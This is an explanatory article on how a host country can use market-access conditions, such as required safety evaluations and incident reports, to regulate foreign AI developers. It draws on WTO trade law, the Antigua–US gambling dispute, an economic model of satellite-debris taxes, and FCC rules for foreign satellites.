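# Market access as leverage over foreign AI developers: safety conditions, levies and their limits

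## How a country can regulate a supplier outside its borders

A market-access condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet before or while it serves customers in a country. Banks, drug makers and satellite operators have faced such conditions for decades. The conditions matter most when the supplier is abroad, because the government then has few other ways to influence it. Satellite regulators, for example, require foreign operators to limit the debris they leave in orbit, and operators that don't comply can lose access to local customers. Governments might use similar conditions to make foreign AI developers test their models for dangerous behaviour and tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

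A hypothetical company keeps all its staff and servers in one country and offers a chatbot online to anyone with a payment card. It has no office or bank account in a second country, but two million people there use the chatbot, some of them in hospitals and ministries. The second country's regulator wants the results of the company's safety tests and prompt notice whenever the chatbot contributes to serious harm. The first country is the home state, where the supplier is based or licensed, and the second is the host state, whose users it serves.

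The regulator first wants to see safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, focused on serious harms. Testers might ask a model for working instructions to make a nerve agent, in hundreds of different wordings, and count how often it gives them. A developer gives notice by filing an incident report with an authority when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. For example, it would file one after learning that criminals had used its model to shut down a hospital's computers.

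### The legal ground

Almost everything the regulator asks about happens in the home state, where the developer trains and tests the model and keeps its logs. The host state's claim to regulate rests on the user, the payment and quite possibly the harm being on its own territory. Product rules have long worked this way. A country that bans lead paint on toys turns away toys that contain it, and foreign factories change their paint, even though the country claims no authority over them. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, takes the same approach to services, and applies to companies with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there.

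In a report on copyright, the European Parliament called for a ban from the EU market on generative AI models whose developers do not follow EU copyright rules in training, even if the training took place on another continent. The report has no legal force, and the European Commission has not started on a law. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes the proposal as a "functional substitute for extraterritorial jurisdiction", a description that fits market-access conditions in general. Britain's competition authority took a narrower approach in a binding 2026 rule on how AI services credit publishers. The rule's duties cover only what a service shows to users in the United Kingdom and do not apply to training.

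A state may make rules about conduct abroad, but its officials cannot search an office or seize a server in another state without that state's consent. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer write in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that states have almost unbounded jurisdiction online, but only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" have the power to enforce their rules abroad.

### What the lever needs

A market-access condition can change what a foreign supplier does only if the host state controls a point of entry to its market, the supplier wants to sell there, and the state can detect a breach and impose a penalty that affects the supplier.

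A country can stop imported toys at customs, but an online AI service doesn't pass through customs. The country therefore has to enforce its rules through internet providers, app stores, card companies, cloud firms or the supplier itself. They often use a geofence, which blocks or allows a service according to where the user appears to be. Video sites, for example, use geofences to make some films unavailable in certain countries. A user can get around a geofence by routing the connection through a server abroad, which makes the user appear to be abroad.

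Cloud companies seem to offer a stronger point of control, because large models need large computers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models at the point where they answer requests, and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in production. This readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not especially skilled. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Checking customers is also harder at this stage than during training, because a training run has one large, identifiable customer, while a running model receives a great number of small requests, many of them from other programs.

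With open-weight models, a country may also have no point of access to control. These are models whose numerical parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run, such as Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1. Other companies can then re-host the model, which means running and offering it on servers that its developer does not control. For example, a cloud firm in a third country can download it and sell access by the hour. A condition on the developer then does not bind the company that serves the users. Ansari treats developer and deployer as separate parties for this reason.

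The supplier must also value access to the market enough to accept the conditions. Meeting a condition costs the supplier something even if no money goes to the host state, which is why an economic model of satellite debris treats such conditions as "virtual taxes". Most of the cost of safety evaluations is fixed. Testing a model costs about the same whether the country has five million users or five hundred million, so the same condition is a far greater burden relative to what the developer can earn in a small market. The burden is slight, though, if a larger market has already required the tests and the second country asks only for a copy of the results. Governments, too, will accept conditions for access to a large enough market. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) suggests that global AI standards could emerge as a condition of access to global markets, and cites China, which had to change how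 it managed state-owned enterprises and strengthen intellectual property protection when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001.

Detection is probably the weakest of the four for AI. A regulator can use the chatbot, but it cannot tell from the outside whether the developer ran a particular test, or ran it honestly. Incident reports are even less reliable, because a year without any could mean that the product is safe or that the company isn't reporting problems. The host state can learn more by running its own evaluations and collecting accounts from hospitals, journalists and former employees, but this takes money and people. When Hacker and colleagues wrote, the EU had set aside 46.5 million euros for its new AI Office, against 116 million for Britain's AI Safety Institute. Most countries have nothing close to either amount.

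A host state cannot collect a fine from a company with no local assets unless the courts in the company's home state choose to enforce it. The host state can still bar the company from its market. It can also act against local businesses that build their products on the foreign model, an approach about which Hacker and colleagues are surprisingly optimistic. These businesses are numerous, mostly small and within reach of local courts, and they have their own reasons to want the model they build on to be well tested. Hacker and colleagues concede, however, that regulating these businesses cannot address every risk, and that enforcing rules against the few big developers abroad is much harder.

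### Comply, withdraw or carry on

A supplier that faces a condition can comply, withdraw from the market, or carry on regardless. A little arithmetic shows how the four requirements bear on the choice. Suppose the market is worth $V$ a year to the supplier and compliance costs $C$. If the supplier carries on regardless, the host state catches it with probability $p$ and closes the gate, but a share $L$ of the use continues anyway. This share is the leakage. Suppose also that revenue follows use and that the host state has no other penalty. Then:

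- complying earns $V - C$;
- withdrawing earns nothing;
- carrying on earns $V - p(1-L)V$ on average.

Compliance pays only if its cost, $C$, is below $p(1-L)V$, where $p$ is the chance of detection, $L$ is the leakage rate and $V$ is the value of the market. If the market is worth $100 million, the chance of detection is 50 per cent and leakage is 40 per cent, the supplier gains from complying only if the condition costs less than $30 million. If the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, that limit falls to $6 million for the same market.

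Companies do withdraw from markets over regulation. If exclusion were the worst penalty for staying, as these assumptions imply, they would have no reason to, because withdrawing brings the same loss immediately. Presumably they also fear fines on assets they hold elsewhere, trouble for employees who travel, or a bad reputation with other regulators. A host state that can threaten any of these has more leverage than a calculation based on exclusion alone would suggest, but it also runs more risk that the supplier will leave and the state will lose access to its test results and incident reports.

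A safety test of the underlying model gives the same information wherever the regulator is, even though a developer can offer a filtered chatbot in one country and an unfiltered one in another. If one country gets these tests done, users elsewhere may benefit without their own governments arranging tests.

### What trade law allows

Most countries have made promises to one another about how they will treat foreign services through the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995), which binds every WTO member. The agreement covers services supplied from one member's territory into another's. The WTO's introduction, *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), gives supply over telecommunications networks as the standard example, and a foreign chatbot fits that description. In the preamble, members also recognise their right to regulate services within their territories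 and to introduce new rules.

In every sector the agreement covers, the most-favoured-nation rule requires a member to treat services and suppliers from any other member no less favourably than like services and suppliers from any other country. This is an obvious difficulty for a bilateral levy, a charge or burden that one country places on all operators from another. Members could list exemptions when they joined, and some 90 of them had exemptions in 2013, mostly for areas such as road transport and audiovisual services. The rule leaves more room for equivalence, in which a host state accepts a home state's rules in place of its own. A member may recognise another country's licences or certificates, by agreement or on its own initiative, if it gives other members a fair chance to show that theirs should be recognised too.

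Further duties depend on what each member wrote in its schedule, a list of the sectors it agreed to open. In a sector with a full market-access commitment, the member may not cap the number of suppliers, the value or quantity of what they sell, the staff they employ or the foreign capital they bring, and may not dictate their legal form. A national-treatment commitment means that foreign suppliers must get an equal opportunity to compete with domestic ones. Identical wording isn't enough if the rule tilts the market in practice. (Such commitments can shape a regulator's habits as well: the American satellite regulator presumes that entry by operators from WTO members is good for competition.)

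A duty to run safety evaluations and file incident reports doesn't look like any of those caps. *Domestic Regulation & Trade in Services*, a set of slides by Roy, a WTO official, separates market access, which is mostly about quantitative limits, from domestic regulation, which is about qualitative and procedural requirements. Test results and incident reports seem to belong with the second. The GATS puts fairly light limits on domestic regulation. Licensing requirements and technical standards breach Article VI:5 if they undercut a commitment in a way that fails certain criteria and that nobody could reasonably have expected when the member made the commitment. The criteria include objectivity, transparency and being no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. Hardly anyone in 1994 expected rules on testing whether chatbots give out nerve-agent recipes, so for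 members whose commitments date from then, a challenge would depend on the criteria, above all on whether the tests are more burdensome than necessary.

A member that breaks a commitment can still plead an exception. Article XIV covers measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health. Its opening clause, known as the chapeau, forbids applying them as arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Article XIV bis covers essential security interests, and *Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) calls it a "broad carve-out" because it overrides the entire agreement. But the article's text refers to military supply, nuclear materials, and war or other emergencies in international relations. A routine reporting duty for chatbots would fit these categories poorly, so public order or health looks like the safer plea.

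WTO members long kept a moratorium on one kind of levy, customs duties on electronic transmissions, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes it as lapsed.

### Antigua against the United States

One dispute tested most of these rules on an online service. The small Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda had a gambling industry that took bets from Americans over the internet. The United States treated this as a crime and prosecuted foreign operators. Antigua complained to the WTO in 2003, and the case, *US–Gambling*, went to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels. Its report, the WTO's *United States* (2005), dealt with three federal statutes, including the Wire Act.

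The WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had committed to opening its gambling market, though the United States denied ever promising this. Its schedule contained a full commitment on "other recreational services (except sporting)", which the Appellate Body read as including gambling. Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, a paper published by the US International Trade Commission, takes the case as a warning that market-access commitments can have "unexpected and undesirable consequences". The same could happen with AI. The WTO's list of sectors included "computer services" long before chatbots were sold, so a government that opened that sector may have committed to more than it intended.

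The United States then argued that the GATS forbids only limits expressed as numerical quotas, and that its statutes contained no numbers. The Appellate Body replied that zero is a quantity, so a ban on remote supply in a sector that a member has opened amounts to a "zero quota", even if the ban closes only one means of delivery, such as the internet. The original panel had pointed out that the American reading would lead to an odd result, since a law prohibiting all foreign services would fall outside the rule if it contained no figure.

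A condition on AI developers can be hard to classify as a quantitative or a qualitative measure. A host state that blocks only developers who refuse to file test results has not banned the service, but the effect on those developers is the same as a ban. The WTO Appellate Body expressly declined to draw a general line between the two kinds of measure, so the classification remains arguable. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* likewise treats the WTO status of the European Parliament's proposed ban as an open question.

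The Appellate Body accepted that the three statutes were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. It also overturned the panel's view that the United States should have held consultations with Antigua first, which helps regulators that want to act without negotiating with every home state. The defence failed at the last step because the United States could not show that its prohibitions applied to domestic and foreign suppliers alike. Another American statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared on its face to let domestic companies take remote bets on horses. The Appellate Body did not decide whether domestic companies really had that right, because the United States had the burden of proof and had not met it. A host state that wants foreign developers to run safety evaluations would therefore be wise to put the same duty on its own developers and not exempt them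 through another law.

Antigua gained little from winning its case. According to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the United States had until 3 April 2006 to bring its laws into line, and a second panel found in March 2007 that it had not done so. ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* describes how the United States then began withdrawing the commitment itself, which the GATS permits in exchange for compensation to the trading partners affected.

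Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by suspending its protection of American intellectual property, because tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antiguans. In December 2007 an arbitrator put Antigua's loss at $21 million a year and capped the retaliation at that amount. Formal authorisation came only on 28 January 2013, as Raja reported in *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*.

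Antigua preferred to seek a settlement, and by January 2025 it had received no money, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). In 2018 its ambassador put the accumulated loss at $315 million, which is fifteen years at the arbitrator's annual figure, and said that no American offer came to even one per cent of the damage. The United States argued that Antigua had made "extreme demands" and that WTO rules do not provide for cash payments. It was still refusing to pay in August 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*).

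A complainant today would have a harder time getting even that far. The European Union's *EU statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting* (2026) says that guaranteed, binding two-stage dispute settlement ended on 11 December 2019, when the Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear cases. The United States has kept the body short of members by vetoing new appointments, and Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports a hundred such vetoes. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body even though it cannot hear the case, and the ruling never becomes binding unless the two sides have agreed on another form of appeal. A powerful home state that dislikes a condition on its AI developers has little reason to spend years on a WTO case when it can threaten tariffs directly, as the United States has done over digital taxes.

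## An economic model of conditions as bilateral virtual taxes

Trade law limits the conditions a country may place on foreign suppliers, but the country must also decide whether a condition is worth imposing. Jain and Rao (2022), in *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management*, study that decision for satellites. In their model, countries cannot stop one another from launching, but each can decide which satellites may serve its own customers and on what terms. These terms, which can be licensing procedures, design requirements or actual fees, are the model's virtual taxes.

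### Open access to orbit

The Outer Space Treaty lets all countries use outer space but forbids them to claim any of it. It also makes each country responsible for supervising its own companies there. No government can keep others out of an orbit, so companies launch satellites until profits fall to zero. Economists call this open access. Each operator considers the risk to its own satellite but ignores the risk that satellite adds for everyone else.

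Jain and Rao write the amount of debris in orbit as

$$D = dS + D_0 - Q$$

Here $S$ is the number of satellites across all fleets and $d$ is the debris each one produces over its life. $D_0$ is legacy debris, left over from earlier activity, and $Q$ is the debris countries prevent or remove. Each unit of debris destroys a given satellite with probability $k$, so a share $1-kD$ of the satellites survives. Above a certain threshold, collisions between pieces of debris create new debris without further launches. Engineers call this runaway growth Kessler syndrome, and in the model it costs every country a large fixed sum.

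A satellite can serve customers in several countries. Service from one satellite is worth $p_j$ in country $j$, and this price stays constant because customers can switch to ground-based services such as cable. Country $j$ then sets a tax $\tau_{ij}$ on fleet $i$, where 0 means free access and 1 means exclusion from the market. The tax is a bilateral levy, so it falls equally on every satellite operated from country $i$. Adding up what is left in each market gives the fleet's after-tax revenue per surviving satellite:

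$$P_i = \sum_j p_j(1-\tau_{ij})$$

Running a fleet of $S_i$ satellites costs $m_iS_i^2$, which means that each additional satellite costs more than the last. Companies stop launching when revenue equals cost, so that $(1-kD)P_iS_i = m_iS_i^2$. Dividing by $S_i$ gives the size of the fleet:

$$S_i = \frac{(1-kD)P_i}{m_i}$$

A fleet is larger when more satellites survive and when more revenue is left after tax. It is smaller when satellites are expensive.

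### One country taxes another's fleet

The paper has no numerical example, but a simple one shows what its equations imply. Two countries each have a satellite fleet. Service from one satellite is worth 1 in each country, and the cost parameter $m$ is 0.002 for both fleets. The product $kd$ is 0.0001, so the debris from one satellite gives any other satellite a one in ten thousand chance of destruction. There is no legacy debris, and nobody removes debris. Country 2 then puts a tax of 0.5 on fleet 1, and country 1 does not respond.

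| | No taxes | Country 2 taxes fleet 1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet 1 | 833 | 638 |
| Fleet 2 | 833 | 851 |
| All satellites | 1,667 | 1,489 |
| Share that survives | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| Benefit to country 1 | 1,389 | 1,268 |
| Benefit to country 2 | 1,389 | 996 |

Fleet 1 shrinks by 195 satellites and fleet 2 grows by 18. Jain and Rao call this growth a rebound. When taxed operators launch less, the orbit becomes safer, and untaxed operators launch more until their profits return to zero. By their Proposition 1, a tax always shrinks the fleet it falls on and enlarges the others, but the growth is always smaller than the reduction, so the total number of satellites falls. In the example, the rebound replaces about 9 per cent of the satellites fleet 1 loses. It would replace half if each satellite's debris were ten times as dangerous.

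The proposition answers a common worry about acting alone, that operators will move to a country with laxer rules. That worry is stronger for taxes at the launch site. Scuderi, in *Use of fiscal measures for addressing space debris*, a chapter in an OECD volume, points out that companies might move their launches to countries without a tax, though few launch sites can substitute for one another today. A market-access condition applies to any operator that serves customers in that market, wherever it launches.

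The tax makes the orbit cleaner but leaves country 2, which sets it, worse off. Jain and Rao measure a country's benefit as the value of the satellite service its customers receive, and by that measure country 2 loses 28 per cent. Fleet 1 has shrunk, and country 2's customers get only half the service it could provide. Survival improves by 1.8 percentage points, which is far too little to compensate. Country 1 taxes nobody but also loses, because the same satellites serve both countries.

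### When countries would choose to tax

Jain and Rao nevertheless expect countries to tax one another's fleets. A country that taxes a foreign fleet gains from a cleaner orbit and from the growth of its own fleet, but loses some of the foreign fleet's service. In their Proposition 4, if there is enough legacy debris, these incentives lead to an equilibrium in which every country taxes every fleet, including its own, and no country has to pay another to take part. Intuitively, debris already destroys so much of the service in a dirty orbit that countries lose little by taxing and gain a lot from a cleaner orbit.

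Proposition 7 connects these taxes to a treaty on clearing debris. Under the treaty, each country does an equal share of the work needed to stay below the Kessler threshold. If one country leaves, the others cut back to the point where it would still rather fill the gap itself than let the catastrophe happen. If that gap is larger than its original share, leaving makes it worse off, so the treaty needs no outside enforcer. According to the proposition, foreign taxes on a country's fleet strengthen its incentive to prevent the catastrophe. They also strengthen its incentive to stay in the treaty if clearing debris is cheap enough or the catastrophe bad enough.

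Two assumptions limit these results. Jain and Rao assume that the taxes raise no money, which keeps attention on the orbit itself. They also leave out national security, which they acknowledge is a main reason countries use orbit. A government that wants to weaken a rival's fleet might welcome damage that counts as a loss in the model, in which case the results overstate the prospects for cooperation. A government whose armed forces depend on satellites might care more about a clean orbit than it does in the model.

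### Does legacy debris make a tax worthwhile?

Proposition 4 doesn't survive a check of its algebra. The check is a new calculation and does not appear in the paper. It starts from the zero-profit condition, which makes each fleet proportional to the survival rate $1-kD$. A country's benefit is the survival rate multiplied by the service from the fleets, so it depends on the square of the survival rate. Writing $A$ for the sum of $P_i/m_i$ over all fleets and solving for debris gives

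$$1-kD = \frac{1-kD_0+kQ}{1+kdA}$$

and country $j$'s benefit is then

$$W_j = (1-kD_0+kQ)^2 \times \frac{p_j\sum_i(1-\tau_{ij})P_i/m_i}{(1+kdA)^2}$$

Legacy debris, $D_0$, appears only in the part before the multiplication sign, and the taxes appear only in the part after it. More legacy debris therefore lowers a country's benefit by the same proportion whatever taxes it sets, and cannot make a harmful tax beneficial. If legacy debris alone destroyed half of all satellites in the example, Country 2's benefit would be 347 without the tax and 249 with it, still a loss of 28 per cent.

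The paper reaches a different conclusion because its condition 32, which compares what a country gains from a cleaner orbit with the service it loses, omits a factor. As printed, legacy debris reduces only the loss, so with enough debris the gain must exceed the loss. The derivatives in the paper's appendix show that the gain should be multiplied by the total number of satellites. Legacy debris reduces that number in the same proportion as the loss, so $D_0$ and $Q$ cancel once the factor is restored.

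The corrected condition also never holds. Starting from no tax, a country's first small tax on any fleet always leaves it worse off, whatever other countries do. In the example, the cleaner orbit makes up for about 6 per cent of the service lost. As the tax on one fleet rises, the country's benefit falls at first and may later rise, so the best tax is always either zero or one that excludes the fleet completely. Exclusion can benefit the country only if the fleets' own debris would destroy more than half of all satellites even in an orbit with no legacy debris. And a country that excluded every fleet would have no satellite service. The equilibrium in which everybody taxes everybody therefore does not exist in the model as written.

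Proposition 7 is also weakened. Jain and Rao treat each further unit of cleaning as benefiting a country less than the last, and they use this marginal benefit where the treaty calculation needs the country's total benefit. The benefit depends on the square of $1-kD_0+kQ$, so each further unit actually brings slightly more than the last. They are still right that taxes reduce the number of satellites, which leaves less debris to clear, so each country's share of the work costs less. But a country with a taxed fleet also benefits less from a clean orbit, as country 1 does in the example, so it has less reason to help.

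Jain and Rao released the paper in May 2022 and revised it that September. EconPapers' *Details about Akhil Sripathi Rao*, an index of Rao's publications, listed no journal version as of November 2026. The errors do not affect Proposition 1, that one country's conditions reduce debris despite the rebound. But the model does not show that countries would set such conditions purely to get more satellite service.

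### What would make a condition pay

If country 2 collects its tax in money and counts each unit collected as equal to a unit of service, it gains about 272, which raises its benefit from 996 to 1,268. That is still less than the 1,389 it had without the tax. Rao, Moretto and colleagues (2023) count revenue in the same way in *OPUS*, a simulation of satellites and debris, because money that companies lose to a tax can still pay for public goods such as removing debris.

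Counting the cost of satellites reveals a larger difference. Before the tax, operators in the example spend 2,778 to provide service worth 2,778, so open access wastes the two countries' entire combined gain. A tax in money leaves 272 after costs, all of it in country 2's treasury, while a tax that consists only of paperwork leaves nothing because operators again spend everything they have left.

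*Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) gets such a favourable result for fees because it uses this kind of cost accounting. It measures the value of the world's commercial satellites after subtracting the cost of replacing them and of the capital tied up in them. It estimates that a yearly fee, starting at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rising to about $235,000 in 2040, would increase that value from roughly $600 billion to $3 trillion. The fee would have to be the same everywhere, but each country could keep what it collected. The result therefore supports a coordinated fee much more than it supports a burden that one country imposes alone and that raises no money.

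A government may also value safety for its own sake. In the example, country 2 gives up 393 units of benefit to raise survival by 1.8 percentage points, so it would have to value each point at about 222 units, or 16 per cent of its total benefit from satellites. That is a lot to give up for a slightly cleaner orbit, but perhaps not for avoiding a catastrophe. Jain and Rao leave the catastrophe out of each country's tax decision because they assume that a country acting alone ignores most of the long-run damage. Suppose Kessler syndrome begins when debris destroys 16 per cent of satellites. The tax reduces the loss from 16.7 to 14.9 per cent, which keeps it below that threshold, so the tax is worthwhile if the catastrophe would deprive country 2 of more than 393 units. Legacy debris does matter here, because it brings the orbit closer to the threshold. Jain and Rao's intuition may therefore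 be right for a reason that their proof does not use.

Nobody knows where the threshold is. *The Economics of Orbit Use* (Rao and Rondina, 2025) finds that Kessler syndrome could emerge at any time between 2040 and 2184, depending mostly on how fast debris multiplies. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) adds that satellites become worse at dodging debris when there is more of it to track. In its model, an orbit can jump from a low level of debris to a high one and stay there. In one example, operators must cut launches to 26 per cent below the tipping point to return to the low level. A modest condition could therefore prevent such a jump but be far too weak to reverse it.

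The most promising kind of condition changes how satellites behave. Jain and Rao hold $d$, the debris from each satellite, constant, so a tax in their model can work only by reducing the number of satellites. They leave cleaner designs to the treaty. Real conditions on debris usually target $d$ directly. Suppose country 2 requires fleet 1 to leave half as much debris, and compliance costs as much as a tax of 0.02. Survival rises to 87.0 per cent, both fleets grow, and country 2's benefit rises from 1,389 to 1,491. Country 2 gains from the requirement as long as compliance costs less than a tax of about 0.12.

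The *OPUS* simulation includes a more realistic version of such a rule. It compares a five-year limit for taking satellites out of orbit after their mission ends with the older 25-year limit. The stricter rule lowers economic welfare at first, because operators crowd into lower orbits and some don't launch at all. By the end of the simulation, the orbit is cleaner and welfare is slightly higher. The numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but it seems plausible that the losses would come immediately and the benefits would take years.

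### From satellites to AI developers

A safety evaluation is more like the requirement to leave less debris than like a plain tax. A host state that asks for one wants the developer to find and correct dangerous behaviour, not to supply fewer AI models. A condition that achieves this at low cost could benefit the host state even if it raises no money. Requiring expensive reports that nobody acts on is only a burden, and the satellite example suggests that a country that does this mostly hurts its own users.

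The assumption of zero profits transfers badly to AI developers. It suits a market with many small operators, and it is becoming doubtful even in orbit. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (Turyshev, 2026) reports about 15,200 working satellites in April 2026, and by October SpaceX's Starlink network had more than 11,000, according to Gopalan and Honnappa. An operator of that size has to worry about its own debris hitting its own satellites. *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* therefore replaces open access with two large rival networks, and finds that networks run as public utilities could increase yearly welfare by up to 12 per cent. The leading AI developers are also few and large. The leverage that access to a market provides depends on how much profit a developer would lose by leaving it.

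Jain and Rao explain in a footnote why exclusion works so well for satellites. They compare orbit with fishing on the high seas. A country that restricts its own fishing boats achieves little, because boats can register under another flag and sell the catch at the world price. Satellite service typically cannot be resold in this way, which gives countries what the footnote calls "an additional locus of control". An operator shut out of a market loses its revenue there, and a tax of 1 means what it says. (Even for satellites this is only mostly true, since people can smuggle terminals into a country that has not licensed the service.)

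AI services are closer to fish. A company in a third country can buy access to a model and sell it on inside an app, and users can get around a geofence. A developer that withdraws may therefore keep a share $\lambda$ of its yearly profit $V$ in the host state's market. Leaving then earns $\lambda V$ and complying earns $V-C$, where $C$ is the yearly cost of complying, so the developer complies if

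$$C < (1-\lambda)V$$

Suppose a developer makes a profit of $40 million a year from a market, and meeting a condition would cost it $10 million. It would earn $30 million by complying. If it would keep 20 per cent of its profit after leaving, it would earn only $8 million by leaving, so it complies. If it would keep 80 per cent, it would earn $32 million by leaving, so it leaves. The two choices earn the same when the share it keeps, $\lambda$, is 0.75, so the developer complies below that share and leaves above it.

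In Jain and Rao's terms, resale limits the virtual tax. A satellite operator will accept almost any burden below the full value of the market, since exclusion would take all of it. An AI developer will accept a burden of at most $1-\lambda$ of its profit there, since it would keep the share $\lambda$ through resale if excluded. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the host state can impose costs of up to a fifth of that profit. Higher costs would drive the developer out but leave it most of its income from that market.

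The share of profit that the developer keeps, $\lambda$, can differ greatly from leakage, which measures use rather than money. If customers keep paying the developer through a foreign connection, the two are about equal. If they move to a re-hosted copy of the model, use continues but the money may go to the company that runs the servers. Leakage is then high and $\lambda$ is low. The developer has a strong reason to comply, but if it leaves anyway, the host state's users still have the model and the regulator no longer gets any reports. A regulator therefore needs to know $\lambda$ to predict the developer's choice, and leakage to predict how exposed its citizens would be. Blocks on AI services in Italy and China provide some evidence about leakage.

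A host state has almost no leverage over a developer that releases an open-weight model for free. A developer that earns only $100,000 a year there, from support contracts, will not pay $10 million for safety evaluations to keep that income. If it earns nothing there, it will not pay anything. Exclusion would also achieve little for the host state, which would do better to put its condition on a local business that earns money from the model, such as a cloud company that re-hosts it. Some developers also sell paid services, and a host state could make access for those services depend on tests of the free model. $V$ would then be the profit from the paid services.

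### What takes the place of debris

Debris harms the companies that create it. In the economic model, it lowers every operator's revenue by reducing the survival rate, so even a selfish operator gains when others create less debris. AI has no close equivalent. If criminals use one developer's AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, rival models still work as well as before. Most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients and does not reduce the developers' profits.

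Reputation is the closest parallel to debris. A serious accident with one model could make customers wary of all of them, or lead governments to restrict the whole industry, harming careful developers along with the careless one. But the accident could also help careful developers, because frightened customers may move to the developer they trust most, whereas debris never benefits careful operators in this way.

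The comparison works better for host states. Debris from a satellite that a country has excluded can still destroy satellites its people rely on, and an attacker abroad can use a model that is unavailable in the host state to attack a hospital there. In both cases the danger depends on what suppliers do everywhere, so a country that controls only its own market can control only part of the danger. Excluding a developer protects against harms from local use, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but does little about attacks from abroad. To reduce the risk of those attacks, the host state needs the developer to change the model itself, which requires the developer to stay in the market and comply.

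Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are like legacy debris. A later condition cannot recall them, just as a new rule on satellite design cannot remove a rocket stage left in orbit in the 1980s. They may matter less as better models replace them, though a model that can help with an attack today will presumably still be able to do so in five years unless defences improve. The removal of debris, $Q$ in the economic model, has no obvious counterpart for AI because nobody can find and delete every copy. Governments can only strengthen the likely targets, for example by fixing the software flaws that attackers would use.

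The rebound also works differently for AI. In orbit, untaxed fleets grow because there is less debris, and the rebound in the example was only 9 per cent. Jain and Rao's model holds prices constant, so it omits a more ordinary reason for rivals to grow: customers switch to them. A user who loses one chatbot can open another within a minute. If a host state puts a condition on developers from only one country and some of them leave, their users may move to developers from another country who have done no tests. Total use would hardly fall, and the average model in use could become more dangerous. A bilateral levy is therefore a riskier tool for AI than for satellites, and a host state has good reason to apply the same condition to every developer that serves its market.

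## United States conditions and fees for foreign satellites

The United States already follows that principle for satellites. A Canadian company that wants American customers files mostly the same paperwork as an American one, observes the same debris limits and pays the same yearly fee. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, runs the system. It regulates satellites because they transmit radio signals, and debris because debris can destroy those satellites, but it has no general authority over outer space.

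### Permission to serve American customers

FindLaw's *Telesat Canada v. Federal Communications Commission*, a 2021 court ruling, explains that until 1997 foreign satellite operators could offer only a few services in the United States. They could do so only after talks between the two governments, and only if American satellites lacked the capacity. Then 69 WTO members agreed to open some or all of their telecommunications markets to one another, and 49 of them, including the United States, promised to open their satellite markets. The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Regulatory Policies to Allow Non-U.S. Licensed Space Stations* (1997) put the American promise into effect, and most of its framework is still in place.

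Under this framework, the FCC presumes that a satellite licensed by a WTO member will be good for competition in the United States. A rival can try to rebut this, and if it succeeds, the FCC will usually attach conditions. The FCC refuses only an applicant that poses a "very high risk to competition" that no condition could cure. The presumption covers only competition, so a WTO member's satellite is not exempt from the debris rules. The FCC also still checks whether the radio spectrum has room for the satellite, whether the operator is qualified, and whether there are objections on grounds such as national security or trade policy.

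Operators from countries outside the WTO face a harder test, because they must show that American satellites have "effective competitive opportunities" in the operator's home country and in every country at the other end of the service. An operator that wanted to link New York with Lagos would have to show that both its home market and Nigeria's were open to American satellites. The same test applies to satellite television and radio from any country, because the WTO commitments did not cover those services.

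In 1997 the FCC decided to license the ground stations in the United States that would communicate with foreign satellites, rather than require a second licence for satellites already licensed in their home countries. This gave the FCC a firm point of control, because American officials can regulate an antenna in Texas whoever owns the satellite.

The current rules, in the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), extend that control. An applicant for a ground station must name a person or company in the United States, available at all hours, with the authority and ability to stop transmissions. Mobile phones that connect directly to satellites don't always need their own licence, but they may use only satellites that the FCC has licensed or admitted to the market. Online AI services have no equivalent of the antenna through which a regulator could exercise this kind of control.

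### What the operator must promise about debris

The debris rules are mostly numerical. An applicant seeking to operate satellites in low orbits must state whether each satellite will meet the following limits, among others.

| Subject | Limit for each satellite |
|---|---|
| Chance that small debris disables it and prevents its disposal | 1 in 100 or less |
| Chance of hitting an object of 10 cm or more | 1 in 1,000 or less |
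| Chance that pieces falling to Earth cause a human casualty | 1 in 10,000 or less |
| Chance that disposal succeeds | 9 in 10 or more |
| Time in orbit after the mission ends | 5 years or less |

Applicants calculate the first three probabilities with NASA's Debris Assessment Software or a more precise tool. They may count the risk of hitting a large object as zero while the satellite can effectively steer out of the way. An applicant that can't meet one of the limits may still get permission, but it must explain why or ask the FCC for a waiver.

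The FCC adopted the five-year limit in September 2022, and a notice in the Federal Register (2024) put it into effect in August 2024. The limit covers satellites that end their missions in orbits below 2,000 kilometres, or pass through them, and then fall back to Earth without control. Amazon and the Canadian operator Telesat later objected that no operator can guarantee a future event. In 2026 the FCC changed the wording, and operators now certify that their satellites "will be designed and operated to" leave orbit within five years. Presumably an operator can still meet this condition if a satellite breaks down and stays in orbit for twenty years.

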